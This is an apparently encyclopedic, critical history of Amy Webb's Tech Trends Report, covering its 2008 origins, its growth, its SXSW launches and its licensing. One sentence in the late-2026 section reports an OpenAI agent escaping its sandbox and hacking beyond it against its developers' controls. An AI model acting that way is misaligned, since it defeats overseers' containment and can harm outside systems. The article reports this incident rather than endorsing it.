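# The Future Today Institute's Tech Trends Report and its launches at SXSW

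## What the report was, and how it began with ten trends for journalists

The Tech Trends Report was a free yearly survey of emerging technology that Amy Webb's consulting firm published until 2025. Webb is an American futurist and former reporter. Each edition described technologies that the firm expected to matter to organisations in the coming years and advised readers how to respond. Its first readers were journalists. The last edition ran to 1,000 pages and covered 15 industries and technologies. In 2026 the firm replaced the report with the Convergence Outlook.

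Webb started out at Newsweek's Tokyo bureau and the Asian Wall Street Journal in Hong Kong, according to a biography published with a podcast interview (Lubetkin Media Companies, 2008). She then set up a consultancy, Webbmedia Group, to prepare the news industry for new technology. The firm became the Future Today Institute (FTI) in 2016, once its work had spread beyond news, and the Future Today Strategy Group (FTSG) in March 2025. FTSG's own timeline dates the firm's founding to 2006, while *Tech trends* (Summers, 2009), a profile for a journalists' conference, dates it to 2005.

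The firm makes its money by advising clients. When the American Press Institute interviewed Webb, the firm was called Webbmedia and its clients included American Express, the City of Chicago and the publisher Time Inc., which had hired it to work out what Time's content should look like on computers without screens. Webbmedia also gave companies monthly and quarterly technology briefings, and published a free monthly report that Webb knew many newsrooms used. The yearly report presumably served partly as advertising for the firm.

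### Trends, signals and scenarios

In the report, "trend" had a narrower meaning than in everyday speech and excluded anything merely popular for a year. In the 2017 edition, the firm defined trends as "new manifestations of sustained change within an industry sector", as quoted in *Technology trends journalists should watch in 2017* on the trade site Journalism.co.uk.

A signal is a single early sign of change, and several signals that come together over time make a trend. Jones (2014) reported in *ONA Staple* that Webb told an audience that year how a bot had written a Los Angeles Times article about an earthquake, using an algorithm by the reporter Ken Schwencke. One such article is a signal, and it becomes part of a trend if other newsrooms start giving routine stories to software and keep doing it.

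Strategic foresight is the practice of planning under uncertainty with trends and scenarios. A scenario is a short account of one way the future could go, which an organisation uses to test its decisions. FTSG's *How do we do what we do?* describes a process that starts with large forces such as economics, demographics and geopolitics, then moves through early signals to "plausible scenarios", which the firm and its client turn into a strategy. A list of trends therefore comes fairly early in the process. Webb made the same point in a 2018 session, telling journalists that "trends are just the beginning" (LeFever and Brown, 2018, *Tech Trends liveblog*).

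Webb also insists that she forecasts rather than predicts. "I don't make predictions," she told Jacoby (2017) in *Was she right?*, and described a process of pattern recognition, modelling and scenario writing. On this view, a prediction is a claim that a certain thing will happen, while a forecast describes where present change seems to be heading and several ways it could turn out, so that people can still influence the outcome.

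Webb used this method in a 2017 talk to journalists. Murray (2017), in *The future is in our hands, Webb says*, described how she sorted 11 trends into three clusters and offered optimistic, pragmatic and catastrophic versions of the future. One cluster included "splinternets", an internet that breaks up into regions with different laws on information. In the pragmatic version, trust in the media keeps eroding while Facebook and Google build expensive regional systems to comply with each region's rules. In the catastrophic version, news organisations collapse after losing their market to start-ups that publish fast, machine-generated news, and democracy collapses too. Webb thought the two equally likely and left out the optimistic version. She then told the room that none of this had happened yet and that different decisions could prevent it.

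The distinction is reasonable, but Webb did not always keep to it. In 2016 she made a prediction with a date, saying that a bot able to check facts in real time would not be ready for that year's American election but would "be here by the next one" (Boteler, 2016, *10 tech trends with futurist Amy Webb*). LeFever and Brown noted that she opened in 2018 by telling the audience she had been correct about the splintering of the internet, so it is fair to ask about her incorrect forecasts too.

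### The 2008 talk

The series goes back to a session at the Online News Association (ONA) conference in Washington, D.C., held from 11 to 13 September 2008. ONA is a professional body for digital journalists, and Webb co-chaired the conference. The official attendance was more than 850, up from about 600 in Toronto the year before, according to Pacific Standard's *ONA ’08* (2008). Attendees were journalists, academics, students and other media professionals, many of whom worked for companies in financial trouble.

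Webb called her session "Ten Tech Trends You've Never Heard Of". A newspaper journalist who attended and called Webb a good friend wrote in *Restructuring in a city up the road from us* (2008) that Webb focused on technologies likely to greatly affect the news business and gave practical examples of how newsrooms could use each one. Pacific Standard's correspondent remembered a demonstration of Spokeo, a site that searched people's social networks and other accounts. Webb had typed in an ex-boyfriend's email address and found his Amazon purchases, which she showed to the room.

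Jacoby's article names ten topics from the talk, so it probably gives the complete list:

- Twitter as a tool for journalists
- on-demand video
- reverse image search, which finds where else a picture appears online
- geobrowsing, or looking up what is near a given place
- news across several screens
- 2D barcodes, now better known as QR codes
- WiMAX and mobile broadband
- cloud computing
- WebOS
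- the semantic web

The title slightly overstated how new the trends were. Twitter was already two years old and growing fast. The semantic web, a scheme for tagging online material so that software can link it, had its own session at the same conference the day before, where Thomson Reuters presented a tagging service. Webb's contribution was mostly to apply these technologies to news.

The session returned the next year in San Francisco as "Ten Tech Trends You've Still Never Heard Of", a title recorded in Nieman Lab's *ONA09* (2009). The list was largely new and included augmented reality, face recognition and the "internet of things". Summers said the purpose was to get journalists in any medium to think further ahead about technology, and quoted Webb's view that journalists should be able to "have a conversation with coders" without becoming coders. From then on the talk was a regular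 event. In 2016 Webb spent so long on chatbots that she reached only five of her ten trends, and one of the chatbots sent the audience a link to the rest.

### From talk to written report

Accounts differ on whether the series began in 2007 or 2008. Summers wrote in 2009 that Webb had given the talk at the last three ONA conferences, which would date the first talk to Toronto in 2007. Almost all the other evidence supports 2008. Jacoby called the 2008 talk Webb's first at ONA, and Webbmedia's slides for 2014 were labeled "7th Annual". SXSW (2021), the Austin festival where Webb later launched the written report, billed that year's edition as the 14th, and FTSG counts the 2025 edition as the 18th. Counting back one edition a year from either puts the first in 2008, the year FTSG itself gives.

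The first edition may not have been a report in the ordinary sense. Accounts from 2008 mention a slide deck, which Webb did not hand out, and an online list of links to some of the ventures she had shown. In 2009 she posted a page of resources, and in 2010 there were notes. The firm most likely counts the talk and its links as the first edition.

By 2014 there was certainly a document. Der Bank Blog's *Strategische digitale Trends für 2014* reprinted Webbmedia's own guide to that year's edition, which gave one page to each of 25 trends. Every page had the same four parts:

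- a key takeaway, short enough for readers to remember and discuss with colleagues
- examples of uses that readers could expect to see during the year
- implications for the reader's business
- a watchlist of companies, founders and researchers to follow

Webbmedia also supplied questions for a planning meeting, such as how competitors were using a trend and which new partners it might make available. Readers were meant to work through the document with their own organisation in mind.

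The next two editions were longer and kept much of this plan. The 2015 edition, which Webbmedia posted on the slide-sharing site SlideShare, included background and a company watchlist for the trends, according to Journalism.co.uk's *Technology trends journalists should watch in 2015*. One trend was "one to few publishing", the return of newsletters, podcasts and very small networks. Webb attributed it to readers having too much to read and no longer trusting algorithms to choose for them. Another was a "Spotify of news", a playlist of stories that would follow a reader from one device to the next. The 2016 edition, which the same site covered in *Technology trends journalists should watch in 2016*, added key insights and examples to help organisations prepare. Its trends included newsroom bots. An early example was Blossom, which The New York Times had built inside the chat program Slack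 to predict how articles would do on social media.

Journalism.co.uk had to pick out the trends that mattered to journalists, because Webbmedia was by then writing for a much wider public. Webbmedia's 2014 planning questions referred to customers, constituents, members and grantees, which covers companies, governments, associations and charities, and a blog for German bankers reprinted them. A year later Webb presented the 2015 trends in Harvard Business Review as an opportunity "for managers in all industries". *A Look at 2015’s Emerging Tech Trends*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, repeated the line. Journalists still got their ten trends at ONA every autumn, but the main report was no longer written specifically for them. In 2017, nine years after a talk meant only for journalists, Webb published a separate edition with 75 trends for journalism and media, which Murray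 described as the first of its kind.

### Was the 2008 list right?

On the morning of Webb's tenth talk, in October 2017, ONA's student newsroom published Jacoby's look back at the first one. Jacoby credited Webb with five successes in the introduction, then assessed how useful each of the other five technologies still was to journalists. Jacoby's verdict was "more right than wrong", and Jacoby added that all ten trends were "in use in one form or another".

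| Technology | The idea in 2008 | What Jacoby found in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| QR codes | Readers scan a printed code to reach a web page, which could transform print advertising | Some publishers were enthusiastic; other experts dismissed the codes as a fad |
| WiMAX and mobile broadband | A successor to Wi-Fi that lets newsrooms assign, edit and plan stories remotely | It worked for a while, until the rival phone standard LTE largely wiped it out |
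| Cloud computing | Reporters write, edit and publish from anywhere | In mass use; the Bangor Daily News ran part of its workflow on Google Docs |
| WebOS | An operating system that makes web browsing more efficient | Android and iOS took the phone market; WebOS survived mainly in smart televisions |
| Semantic web | Tagged data lets software connect related pages | The New York Times and the BBC published their content as linked data |

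Most of the ten trends were already in use in some form when Webb gave the talk, so the fact that they were still "in use in one form or another" nine years later is weak evidence of her foresight. A harder test is whether a technology became important to news, or at least held its market. Cloud computing clearly passes, and the semantic web passes in part, since large publishers adopted it. WiMAX fails, as does WebOS by Jacoby's account. QR codes also fail, since they had not transformed print advertising by 2017, although Webb had returned to them in both 2009 and 2010.

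The WebOS entry may be unfair to Webb. Jacoby took the term to mean the system on Palm's phones, but Palm did not announce that product until January 2009, four months after the talk. In September 2008, "WebOS" more likely meant an operating system that runs in the browser, an idea that was more successful than Palm.

Of the other five trends, Jacoby gave figures only for Twitter, which had about 70 million American users by 2017, nearly 60 percent of whom got news there. The article counts on-demand video, image search, geobrowsing and multiple screens as successes without further evidence, though all four are plausible. If all five were successes, Webb scores six or seven out of ten on the harder test, and "more right than wrong" is still correct, but that result depends on the trends that Jacoby examined least.

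The check was not independent either, because the student newsroom belonged to the association that hosted the talk, and Webb had sat on the association's board. An earlier look back, the Online News Association's *Tech trends* (2010), promised "hits and misses" from the 2009 list but relied on Webb's own comments. She called three of the ten trends "huge" and conceded no misses, attributing any shortcoming to news organisations being slow to adopt something.

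Under WiMAX, Webb's broader claim was that fast mobile connections would let journalists run their work from outside the office. They did, but over LTE. An editor who had reorganised the newsroom around remote reporting would have benefited from the 2008 talk, while one who had bought WiMAX equipment would have had to replace it.

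## How the report grew to 1,000 pages: the 2025 edition

The report had 25 trends in 2014 and nearly 700 in 2024. In every pair of consecutive editions with available counts, the later edition has more trends.

| Edition | Trends | Volumes | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 1 | – |
| 2015 | 55 | 1 | – |
| 2016 | 81 | 1 | – |
| 2017 | 159 | 1 | – |
| 2018 | 225 or 235 | 1 | – |
| 2019 | 315 | 1 | – |
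| 2020 | – | 1 | – |
| 2021 | 502 | 12 | – |
| 2022 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 666 (another source: 325) | – | – |
| 2024 | nearly 700 | 16 | about 980 |
| 2025 | "hundreds" | 15 | 1,000 |

A dash marks a missing figure. Some of the other figures are uncertain. For 2018, VentureBeat's *China will become the world's unchallenged AI hegemon, says tech trends report* (2018) gave 225 trends, while the firm's own description, reprinted in a blog post called *2018 Tech Trends Report*, gave 235. Either could fit the edition itself, Future Today Institute's *2018 Trend Report* (2018), which gave "more than 225". For 2023, Creativity Squared's *Amy Webb's 2023 Emerging Tech Trend Report Keynote at SXSW 2023* (2023) gave 325, far below the other figure of 666. The higher figure is more likely, because 325 would mean that the number of trends had fallen by a third in two years and then doubled in one.

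The number of trends also depends on how finely the firm divides its material. The 2025 AI volume, for example, has separate entries for "mixture of experts", a way of building one model out of specialised parts, and for a variant of it from Chinese researchers. Still, coverage clearly widened. About 70 of the 225 trends in 2018 concerned AI, according to VentureBeat, while the 2025 AI volume alone had about 120 entries.

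### The split into volumes

By 2019, the Future Today Institute was already telling readers not to attempt the report in one sitting. That year's edition, *Tech Trends Report* (2019), combined 315 trends with more than four dozen scenarios. Seale, in *Future Today Institute annual Tech Trends Report*, attributed the report's growth largely to the number of technologies advancing at once.

In 2021, FTI split the report's 500-odd trends into 12 volumes by subject, so a banker could read the one on blockchain and financial technology and skip the one on biotechnology and agriculture. Webb announced the change on Twitter, explaining that the "cataclysmic events of 2020" had led to hundreds of new signals. NISO's *2021 Tech Trends Report Released From Future Today Institute* (2021), a notice from an American standards body for libraries and publishers, repeated the firm's estimate that each volume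 took about fifty minutes to read, or ten hours for the set.

For a time the firm also sold or sent out the report as a printed book. Palatucci (2025), who works for FTSG, wrote in *Making the Most of FTSG's 2025 Tech Trends Report* that the book had become too cumbersome for most readers and shipping partners. Palatucci recommended that readers first decide why they were reading, then read the executive summary, followed by up to three volumes in any order. The volumes average about 67 pages, so a reader who took this advice would read up to about 250 pages, a quarter of the report.

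### What the 2025 edition contained

The 2025 edition, which Webb later said the firm had known would be the last, consisted of 15 volumes and a separate executive summary. On its download page, Future Today Strategy Group (2025) listed sample trends for each volume. Judging by these, nine volumes covered industries and six covered technologies:

- **Industries:** building, climate and energy, entertainment, health care, hospitality, finance and insurance, news, supply chains, and space
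- **Technologies:** AI, biotechnology, computing, virtual reality, robotics and transport, and blockchain

The volumes share a template. Future Today Strategy Group's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has 22 pages of introduction before the first trend, including five things to know, recent and coming events, people to watch, opportunities and threats, and recommended investments. The group's *News & Information* (2025) opens with the same sections, except for a timeline and a glossary.

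Future Today Strategy Group's *Executive Summary* (2025) is 48 pages long and built around ten takeaways:

1. AI, sensors and biotechnology merge into "living intelligence".
2. Action models eclipse language models.
3. Robots leave the factory floor.
4. AI agents set their own goals and carry out complex decisions.
5. Metamaterials, which engineers design to have properties not found in nature, change how people build.
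6. Rival technology companies share computing power and data.
7. Extreme weather speeds up innovation.
8. Nuclear power returns, because AI needs electricity.
9. Quantum computing becomes practical as error correction improves.
10. Private companies create an economy between the Earth and the Moon.

The report gives each takeaway two pages, which describe how the change will affect business and society by 2030 and how the firm's clients are responding, and include a statistic or a quotation. The statistics are worth checking before reuse. Citing the World Economic Forum, FTSG says the space economy will be worth $1.8 billion by 2035, but on the next page it reports that companies and space agencies are investing more than $100 billion in the region between the Earth and the Moon alone. The first figure should almost certainly be $1.8 trillion.

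Living intelligence comes first because Webb thinks it will speed up the others. The firm defines it as systems that can "sense, learn, adapt, and evolve". Sensors collect data from bodies, machines and buildings, and AI learns from the data. Biotechnology extends this process to living matter, so the system can change its surroundings and learn from the result. Webb argues that most companies overlook living intelligence because they watch only AI.

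FTSG's examples of living intelligence are weaker than the idea. It mentions health care companies that combine AI diagnosis with continuous monitoring of patients, factories that adjust their own processes, and shops that respond to customers' behaviour, all of which need AI and sensors but not engineered biology. A chapter on energy in the AI volume has a better example, Brainoware, an Indiana University system that joins electronics to lab-grown human brain tissue and can recognise speech patterns. But Brainoware is a laboratory experiment, far from the competitive advantage that FTSG promises companies that adopt living intelligence early.

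### From trends to decisions

FTSG offers a four-part framework for using the trends. An organisation first identifies the technologies that will affect it in the next 12 to 36 months ("strategic horizon scanning"). It then checks whether its culture, staff and processes could cope ("organizational readiness"), maps where disruption could come from, including unlikely places ("risk and disruption mapping"), and draws up plans it can change quickly ("action planning"). The firm also lists ten things every organisation should do now, such as requiring board members to understand technology and setting up safe places to test it. The advice is sensible, but hardly any of it depends on the 2025 trends.

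The "time of impact" page is more specific. It is a grid of 19 industries and 13 technologies, and in each of the 247 cells FTSG judges when the technology will affect the industry: now, in one to three years, three to five, five to seven, seven to ten, or not enough to matter. An insurer, for example, can check whether FTSG expects quantum computing to affect insurance now or later. But FTSG does not explain individual cells or define what counts as an impact.

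The AI volume has its own timeline, which places 22 developments on a scale from the present to more than 20 years ahead. The firm at least lists what could alter the timing there, including investment, regulation, public opinion and press coverage. It treats research breakthroughs as "wild cards" because nobody can predict when they will happen.

According to the summary's methodology page, the firm's staff look for trends in patents, scientific papers, investment, regulation, news coverage and other data. A proprietary system detects signals and groups them by theme. The firm tests the groups against "standardized criteria", then assesses the direction, momentum and timing of those that pass. Outside experts help refine the results. FTSG does not publish the criteria or how many groups it rejects, so nobody outside the firm can repeat the process. It discloses that it advises some of the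 companies named in the report, though it owns no shares in them. On the same page, the firm dates its annual report to 2007, a year earlier than it does elsewhere.

Some entries do not meet the firm's own definition of a trend. In the summary, the firm requires a trend to show "measurable changes occurring over time" and excludes uncertainties, whose outcomes nobody can know. The AI volume, for example, includes personal large action models, which would learn from one person's messages, purchases, location and health data and eventually make decisions for that person. The firm concedes that these models are "still largely theoretical", so there is little to measure, and by its own definition they belong among the uncertainties.

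### One entry, from definition to advice

The AI volume's entry on Brazil shows the format at its best. It opens with the release of a draft AI law by a special commission of the Brazilian Senate in late 2022. FTSG then explains that the draft resembles the European Union's approach, with a similar definition of AI and risk-based categories, and that Congress had not yet enacted it. In the meantime, Brazil relied on general laws such as those on data protection and consumer rights.

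The second half advises chief executives of companies in Brazil to comment on the bill through their industry associations and start preparing for the rules it would probably bring on transparency, fairness and human oversight. Their companies can reuse the work they have done to comply with European law. This is good advice for a company that also sells in Europe, even if the bill fails, because it has to do most of the work anyway. A company with only Brazilian customers would take a bigger risk by preparing early.

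Most of the technical entries stop sooner. The one on large action models defines them as AI that carries out tasks, gives an example, and warns that such systems need access to a user's screen and files, but it makes no recommendations. Those are on a page near the front of the volume and apply to AI in general. There, FTSG tells companies to keep records of how their AI systems reach decisions and to modernise their data systems, which it warns can cost five to ten times the budget of the first AI project.

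### AI safety and governance

The AI volume has a chapter of 18 entries on safety, ethics and society. Most concern harm done by people using AI or caused by flawed training data: deepfakes, racial and political bias, data poisoning, and the surveillance of citizens, workers and schoolchildren. Some describe possible remedies and their limits. For example, watermarks can identify AI-generated content, but people who want to deceive will not use them, so FTSG raises the option of marking human work instead. Another entry covers an index that scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score in May 2024 was 58 out of 100.

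Two entries deal with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human goals, and both are mainly about companies. One covers OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its Superalignment team and continue its safety work across other teams, along with the arguments for and against a dedicated team. The other is about whether Anthropic's work with the defence contractor Palantir fits its founding mission. They contain little about how a model could come to pursue the wrong goal, or how anyone would notice. None of the 18 entries deals with models that cheat on tests or get around their developers' controls.

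Governance gets fuller treatment, in a separate chapter on five jurisdictions. In the United States, members of Congress had introduced more than 120 bills on AI, most of which had stalled, and companies faced a patchwork of state and local rules that often conflict. The EU's AI Act sorts uses into four tiers:

- prohibited uses, such as social scoring
- high-risk uses, such as medical devices and the pricing of health insurance, which carry the strictest duties
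- limited-risk uses, such as chatbots, which must meet transparency requirements
- minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters, which the law largely leaves alone

FTSG says that China promotes AI while controlling it tightly, and that the United Arab Emirates relies mostly on voluntary guidelines. The chapter mainly covers what companies must do to comply. Elsewhere, the volume covers the military use of AI, including a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

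### Three AI takeaways in late 2026

FTSG correctly predicted that AI would move from talking to doing, but its takeaway that action models would eclipse language models was wrong. In the summary, FTSG contrasted language models, which learn from text, with action models, which learn from behavioural data that sensors collect. By late 2026, language models were carrying out tasks themselves, having learned to use software and other tools. The AI volume already included evidence of this, since its early example of a large action model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic that could read a screen, move the cursor and click.

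The claim that agents set their own goals is harder to judge because "goal" can mean two things. An agent that breaks an assigned task into steps sets its own intermediate goals, and agents in 2026 do this routinely. Choosing what to work on in the first place is a much bigger step. On 24 July 2026 Sam Jordan, who had co-written the opening letter of the AI volume, opened a post on FTSG's site with news that an OpenAI agent had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and gone on to hack outside it. The agent took steps its developers had tried to prevent, but it could have been pursuing an assigned goal, so the incident alone doesn't show that it had set a new one. In the 2025 summary, FTSG reported that clients were increasingly worried about security and control.

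The third claim is that AI agents "could automate 80% of coding tasks by 2030". FTSG attributes it to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) but gives no title or year, so readers cannot easily check what the researchers measured. The claim has held up well as a guide to the direction of change and may prove too cautious, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies by late 2026. Whether it reaches 80% depends on what counts as a coding task. Some companies may already have reached that share if the term covers only writing code, but the share is lower if it includes deciding what to build and checking that it works. Ordinary companies are probably further behind.

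### Could anyone score the report?

The report's forecasts can be checked only in part. The entries in the AI volume carry no probabilities and few dates, and those with dates tend to be hedged. FTSG writes, for example, that within five years every professor "might" have an AI counterpart, which will still be true if that has not happened by 2030. The grid and the timeline do have dates, but without a definition of impact, the firm could defend almost any cell.

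A few claims are precise enough to check. In the AI volume's list of coming events, FTSG expected Apple to present a new Siri with generative AI in June 2025, but Apple did not. The 2021 edition, in a passage NISO reproduced, predicted that AI would probably surpass SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, by the end of that year. Microsoft's DeBERTa model had already beaten the test's human baseline in January, two months before the edition came out. Two cases are too few to judge the firm, but they show that it could have written more forecasts that people can check.

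Webb says this is the wrong test. In the letter that opens the summary, she writes that the report "isn't designed to predict the future" and that the aim is to "get your decisions right in the present". In the AI volume, she and Jordan write that nobody can know exactly how AI will change the world in the coming months and that leaders need "a strategic compass, not a crystal ball".

Webb has a point, because a company can prepare for several futures without knowing which one will arrive, as the advice on Brazil shows. But many decisions depend on timing. An insurer that puts off work on quantum computing because the grid shows a distant impact is relying on a forecast, even if FTSG doesn't call it one, and will suffer if the forecast is wrong. Weather forecasts also help people make decisions, and including probabilities makes them more useful. Webb's own letter is not especially cautious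 either. She writes that the decisions of the next five years "will determine the long-term fate of human civilization" and that this is not hyperbole.

If the report is meant to improve decisions, the natural test is whether organisations that used it made better ones. FTSG advises hundreds of organisations, so it was well placed to find out. The summary describes what clients are exploring, piloting and worrying about, but does not compare their results with those of other organisations.

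## The SXSW launches, the free download and the audience

The 2017 edition came out in December 2016. Webb released the next one on 11 March 2018, on stage at SXSW, the technology, film and music festival in Austin. This appears to have been the report's first launch there. SXSW advertised the session in its listing, *2018 Emerging Tech Trends Report* (2018), as an analysis of the year's trends and scenarios for business, government and society. Lorek (2018), publisher of the Austin site Silicon Hills News, found the ballroom full that Sunday morning. Webb gave the audience a link to the whole report.

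For a few years the firm issued two reports a year. It released a report for journalists at the Online News Association (ONA) conference each autumn, starting in 2017, and a general report in the new year. Both 2018 launches were in Austin, because ONA met there that September, as Christian recorded in *Just released from the Future Today Institute*. Webb launched another edition for journalists a year later, according to ONA's *12th Annual Tech Trends in Journalism* (2019). By 2022 the general report included a volume on news.

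### A fixture of the festival

The SXSW session soon had a following. MediaCat's *SXSW* (2023) called it one of the most highly anticipated of the festival. Business podcast host Jeff Berman said in Masters of Scale's *Prepare for a 'technology supercycle'* that people "literally camp out" to hear it. Webb gave the opening keynote of the technology conference at SXSW's first festival outside Texas, held in Sydney in 2023. Dunton, in *Five insights gleaned from SXSW headliner Amy Webb on the future of AI*, called her "an institution". Podcast hosts and festival-goers tend to be generous with praise, but their accounts agree, and the room was already full in 2018.

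By 2025 the launches had a settled format. In *Amy Webb Launches 2025 Emerging Tech Trend Report* (2025), SXSW told returning visitors to expect an "extra-special treat", the phrase it had used in both previous years. Silicon Hills News reported that Webb described several technologies merging, gave startling examples, showed scenarios in which products made for comfort became tools of political control, and closed by telling people that their decisions create the future. She had ended the 2018 session similarly, asking the audience to fight for the future they wanted. SXSW listed her 2026 session in advance as another report launch.

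### March 2021: an online launch, shown twice

The pandemic stopped the 2020 festival, so Webb instead held a session for SXSW that May, with optimistic and catastrophic scenarios and time for questions. According to SXSW's *Amy Webb's Emerging Tech Trends for 2020* (2020), she also promised the audience a folder of research and tools, an interactive version of the report, and the RSS feed she used to follow the news.

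The 2021 festival was entirely online. Webb's session ran for 70 minutes on the afternoon of 16 March, the opening day, and SXSW's *ENCORE* (2021) lists a repeat scheduled for noon on 20 March. According to SXSW's *Amy Webb Launches 2021 Emerging Tech Trend Report* (2021), Webb planned to cover the trends, show scenarios for business, government and society, and finish by giving everyone the report and a digital folder of free research.

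*What Does A Recent Trend Study Tells Us About The Future* (Diana, 2021) reprinted Webb's announcement, which listed the 12 volumes, a "Book Zero" on the firm's methods and a 504-page PDF of everything together. Diana, who blogs about the future of business, wrote in a post on 3 May, seven weeks after the launch, that he had just finished reading the report.

Much of the coverage was about the written report, and each outlet chose what suited its readers. NISO, writing for librarians and publishers, described a scenario in which blockchains become a permanent index of who wrote and edited a text. Governments and companies could then no longer quietly delete or alter material, and small newsrooms could keep archives they would otherwise struggle to maintain. *Futurist Amy Webb highlights tech trends relevant to communications professionals*, from the news publishers' association INMA, covered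 the presentation. Webb said the lesson of the pandemic was that organisations had to be flexible, and that they could do this better "by modeling possible scenarios".

### March 2024: the "technology supercycle"

Webb built the 2024 launch around the idea that technology had entered a supercycle. In economics, a supercycle is a period of years or decades when lasting changes in the economy create booming demand and push the prices of commodities and other assets unusually high. Diana (2024), in *Future Today Institute*, quoted the LinkedIn post in which Webb announced the technology supercycle.

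Her argument starts from the general-purpose technology, one that changes the whole economy, as the steam engine and electricity did. Earlier supercycles, in Webb's account, each had one such technology behind them. The present one has three:

- artificial intelligence
- biotechnology
- the "connected ecosystem of things", meaning wearables, sensors and other networked devices

Progress in one technology speeds up the others. Barnes & Thornburg's *The 'Technology Supercycle'* (2024) quotes Webb comparing this to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning once it has started. Wearables intended for hospitals and professional sport led to a consumer market for smartwatches and rings. The new products were useful, so they attracted the investment and skilled people that made further advances possible.

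The flywheel is a reasonable account of how smartwatches spread, but Webb's larger claim about a supercycle is much harder to test. Economists can look for a commodity supercycle in prices and demand, but Webb offered no comparable measure. The Future Today Institute (2024) wrote in its volume on computing that every technology connects to the supercycle "in some way", a claim so broad that it fits almost any outcome. At the 2025 session, Webb added that the expansion would eventually end in a correction or realignment, which brought her version closer to the economists'.

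The talk opened with technical trouble. According to Video Highlight's *Amy Webb Launches 2024 Emerging Tech Trend Report*, an automated summary of SXSW's recording, Webb then distinguished trends from fads, introduced the supercycle, and said that fear and uncertainty were pushing leaders into short-term planning. She called everyone alive today "Gen T", for transition, and then discussed the three technologies in turn.

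Webb showed her failed attempts to make AI image generators draw a chief executive who was not a white man. Even a request for the head of a tampon company produced a man. She used this to argue that AI developers had little incentive to fix bias. She then discussed openly released models, whose safety limits other people can remove. One scenario involved a faked event, with many pieces of false evidence released at once from different sources.

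The section on connected devices had the most scenarios. In one, office software gives an insurance worker instant summaries and reports, until the AI makes something up and an automated process sends it out. In another, grocery prices change constantly and differ between customers, and people have to hand over personal data to afford food. In a third, malware responds to a person's physical movements. Webb also showed new products, including a wearable pin from the start-up Humane. She saw the pin as a sign of where computing was going, despite the scepticism about it. Humane stopped selling it in February 2025, less than a year after its release.

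Webb's last topic was biotechnology. She described computers that use living brain cells, then imagined companies ordering one grown from a particular person's cells, which raises the question of whose brain a company would choose. She finished by advising governments to set up a "department of transition" and encourage skilled trades such as plumbing, and companies to map the partners and customers they depend on.

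Most of these scenarios were warnings. The written report was more balanced, at least in 2019, when only 11 of its 48 scenarios were catastrophic and 17 were optimistic. Frightening stories can hold an audience's attention for an hour, but people who saw only the talk may have thought the firm was more pessimistic than its report suggested.

According to SXSW (2024), the audience would receive a special festival edition of the report. Webb also invited them to master classes on trends and strategy. She and a colleague were teaching foresight at the festival that year, and SXSW promoted their classes as career development for conference badge holders.

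### What the press made of the talks

Most accounts of the 2024 launch repeated Webb's ideas without testing them. Silicon Hills News reduced the talk to 30 numbered points, two of which described AI as the "everything engine". Wenneker (2024), in *[SXSW 2024] Amy Webb*, writing for a Kenyan technology site, reported that people would soon control AI directly with their thoughts. The other two accounts reported a different, less dramatic claim, that AI would learn to predict people's actions from sensor data. Wenneker runs a group of film production companies and was attending the festival, so the article was closer to a visitor's impressions than to a news report. NAB Amplify, a site for broadcasters, was more alarmed and complained that only "a handful of profit-driven techno-capitalists" were in charge.

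The 2018 coverage shows how easily a forecast could change when journalists reported it. VentureBeat wrote that, according to Webb, people would do more than half of all computing by voice by 2021. Lorek reported her as saying that half the people in developed countries would use their voices with machines by then. Lorek's more modest version may well have come true, but VentureBeat's was badly wrong. The firm seems to have meant something like VentureBeat's version, because the Future Today Institute's *2019 Tech Trends Report* (2019) forecast that about half of its readers' interactions with computers would be by voice by the end of 2020.

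The American journalism institute Poynter (2018) conceded that Webb's predictions could sound like "prognostic poppycock" but said, without giving examples, that her track record strongly suggested otherwise.

### How the firm gave the report away

Webb's most generous release came in October 2017, when she put ten years of her work, including her research tools, in a Dropbox folder and gave the link to everyone at her ONA talk. "I'm open-sourcing all of my IP," she told Murray (2017), in *Download all of futurist Amy Webb's work on Saturday*. She said she did it because she was alarmed about journalism. None of her models of current trends showed news organisations surviving in their present form for another 15 years, and she wanted editors to use the tools themselves.

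After that, readers usually got the report from a public download page, which Webb advertised from the stage and on social media. NISO noted that in 2021 they could download any volume without registering. The following year, the Future Today Institute (2022) offered all 14 volumes free until 30 June, after which it planned to charge a "nominal fee" for everything except the summary and the scenarios. The firm can't have expected much from the fee, since its licence allowed anyone who had downloaded the report by then to keep sharing it for free.

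That licence was a Creative Commons one, a standard form that lets authors give up some of their rights and keep the rest. The 2019 edition allowed readers to adapt the material and publish the result, provided they did so under the same terms and made no commercial use of it. By 2022 the firm had switched to a stricter version, CC BY-NC-ND. The letters stand for attribution, non-commercial and no derivatives, and the Future Today Institute's *Creative Commons License* page explained what they meant in practice:

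| Use | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Copying the report for colleagues or a class | Yes, with credit and a link to the licence |
| Adapting it for private use | Yes |
| Publishing a changed version | No |
| Using it in marketing or work for clients | No |
| Implying that the firm endorses the user | No |
| Adding legal or technical locks to a copy | No |

A lecturer could therefore give students the whole AI volume but would need permission to publish a shortened version or a translation. A rival consultant could not paste its pages into a presentation for a client. The terms are fair for a free report, but they don't fit the word "open-sourcing", since open-source licences normally allow changes and commercial use. Roberts (2018), in *A Look Back*, went further, writing for SXSW that Webb had put her work into the public domain. That would have meant giving up her copyright, which the firm's licences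 did not do.

By 2025 the firm wanted readers' information in exchange for the report. On *Futurist Amy Webb*, a page of links to her work, Webb told readers to click a button and "provide your details" to get that year's edition. The request was small, but it gave the firm a list of people interested in what it sells.

### What a consulting firm gains

On Masters of Scale, Berman described Webb's publishing as partly a way to market her work, and she did not object. She said the firm publishes a lot and makes it free, then added, "I run a very for-profit company, though." Its customers were mainly the world's largest corporations and governments.

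Almost every step of the free distribution helped to sell something. In 2022, readers who wanted more could register for any of 11 briefings on separate subjects. The attribution rule required copies to carry the firm's name, and the ban on commercial use stopped competitors from using the report with their own clients. A single large consulting contract could probably pay for much of the free publishing, although the firm has not published figures for either. These commercial benefits don't make Webb's concern for journalism insincere, since she gave the most to newsrooms, which were unlikely to be her best customers.

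### How many people read it?

The firm and the festival published a figure for the audience nearly every year, but they changed what they were counting.

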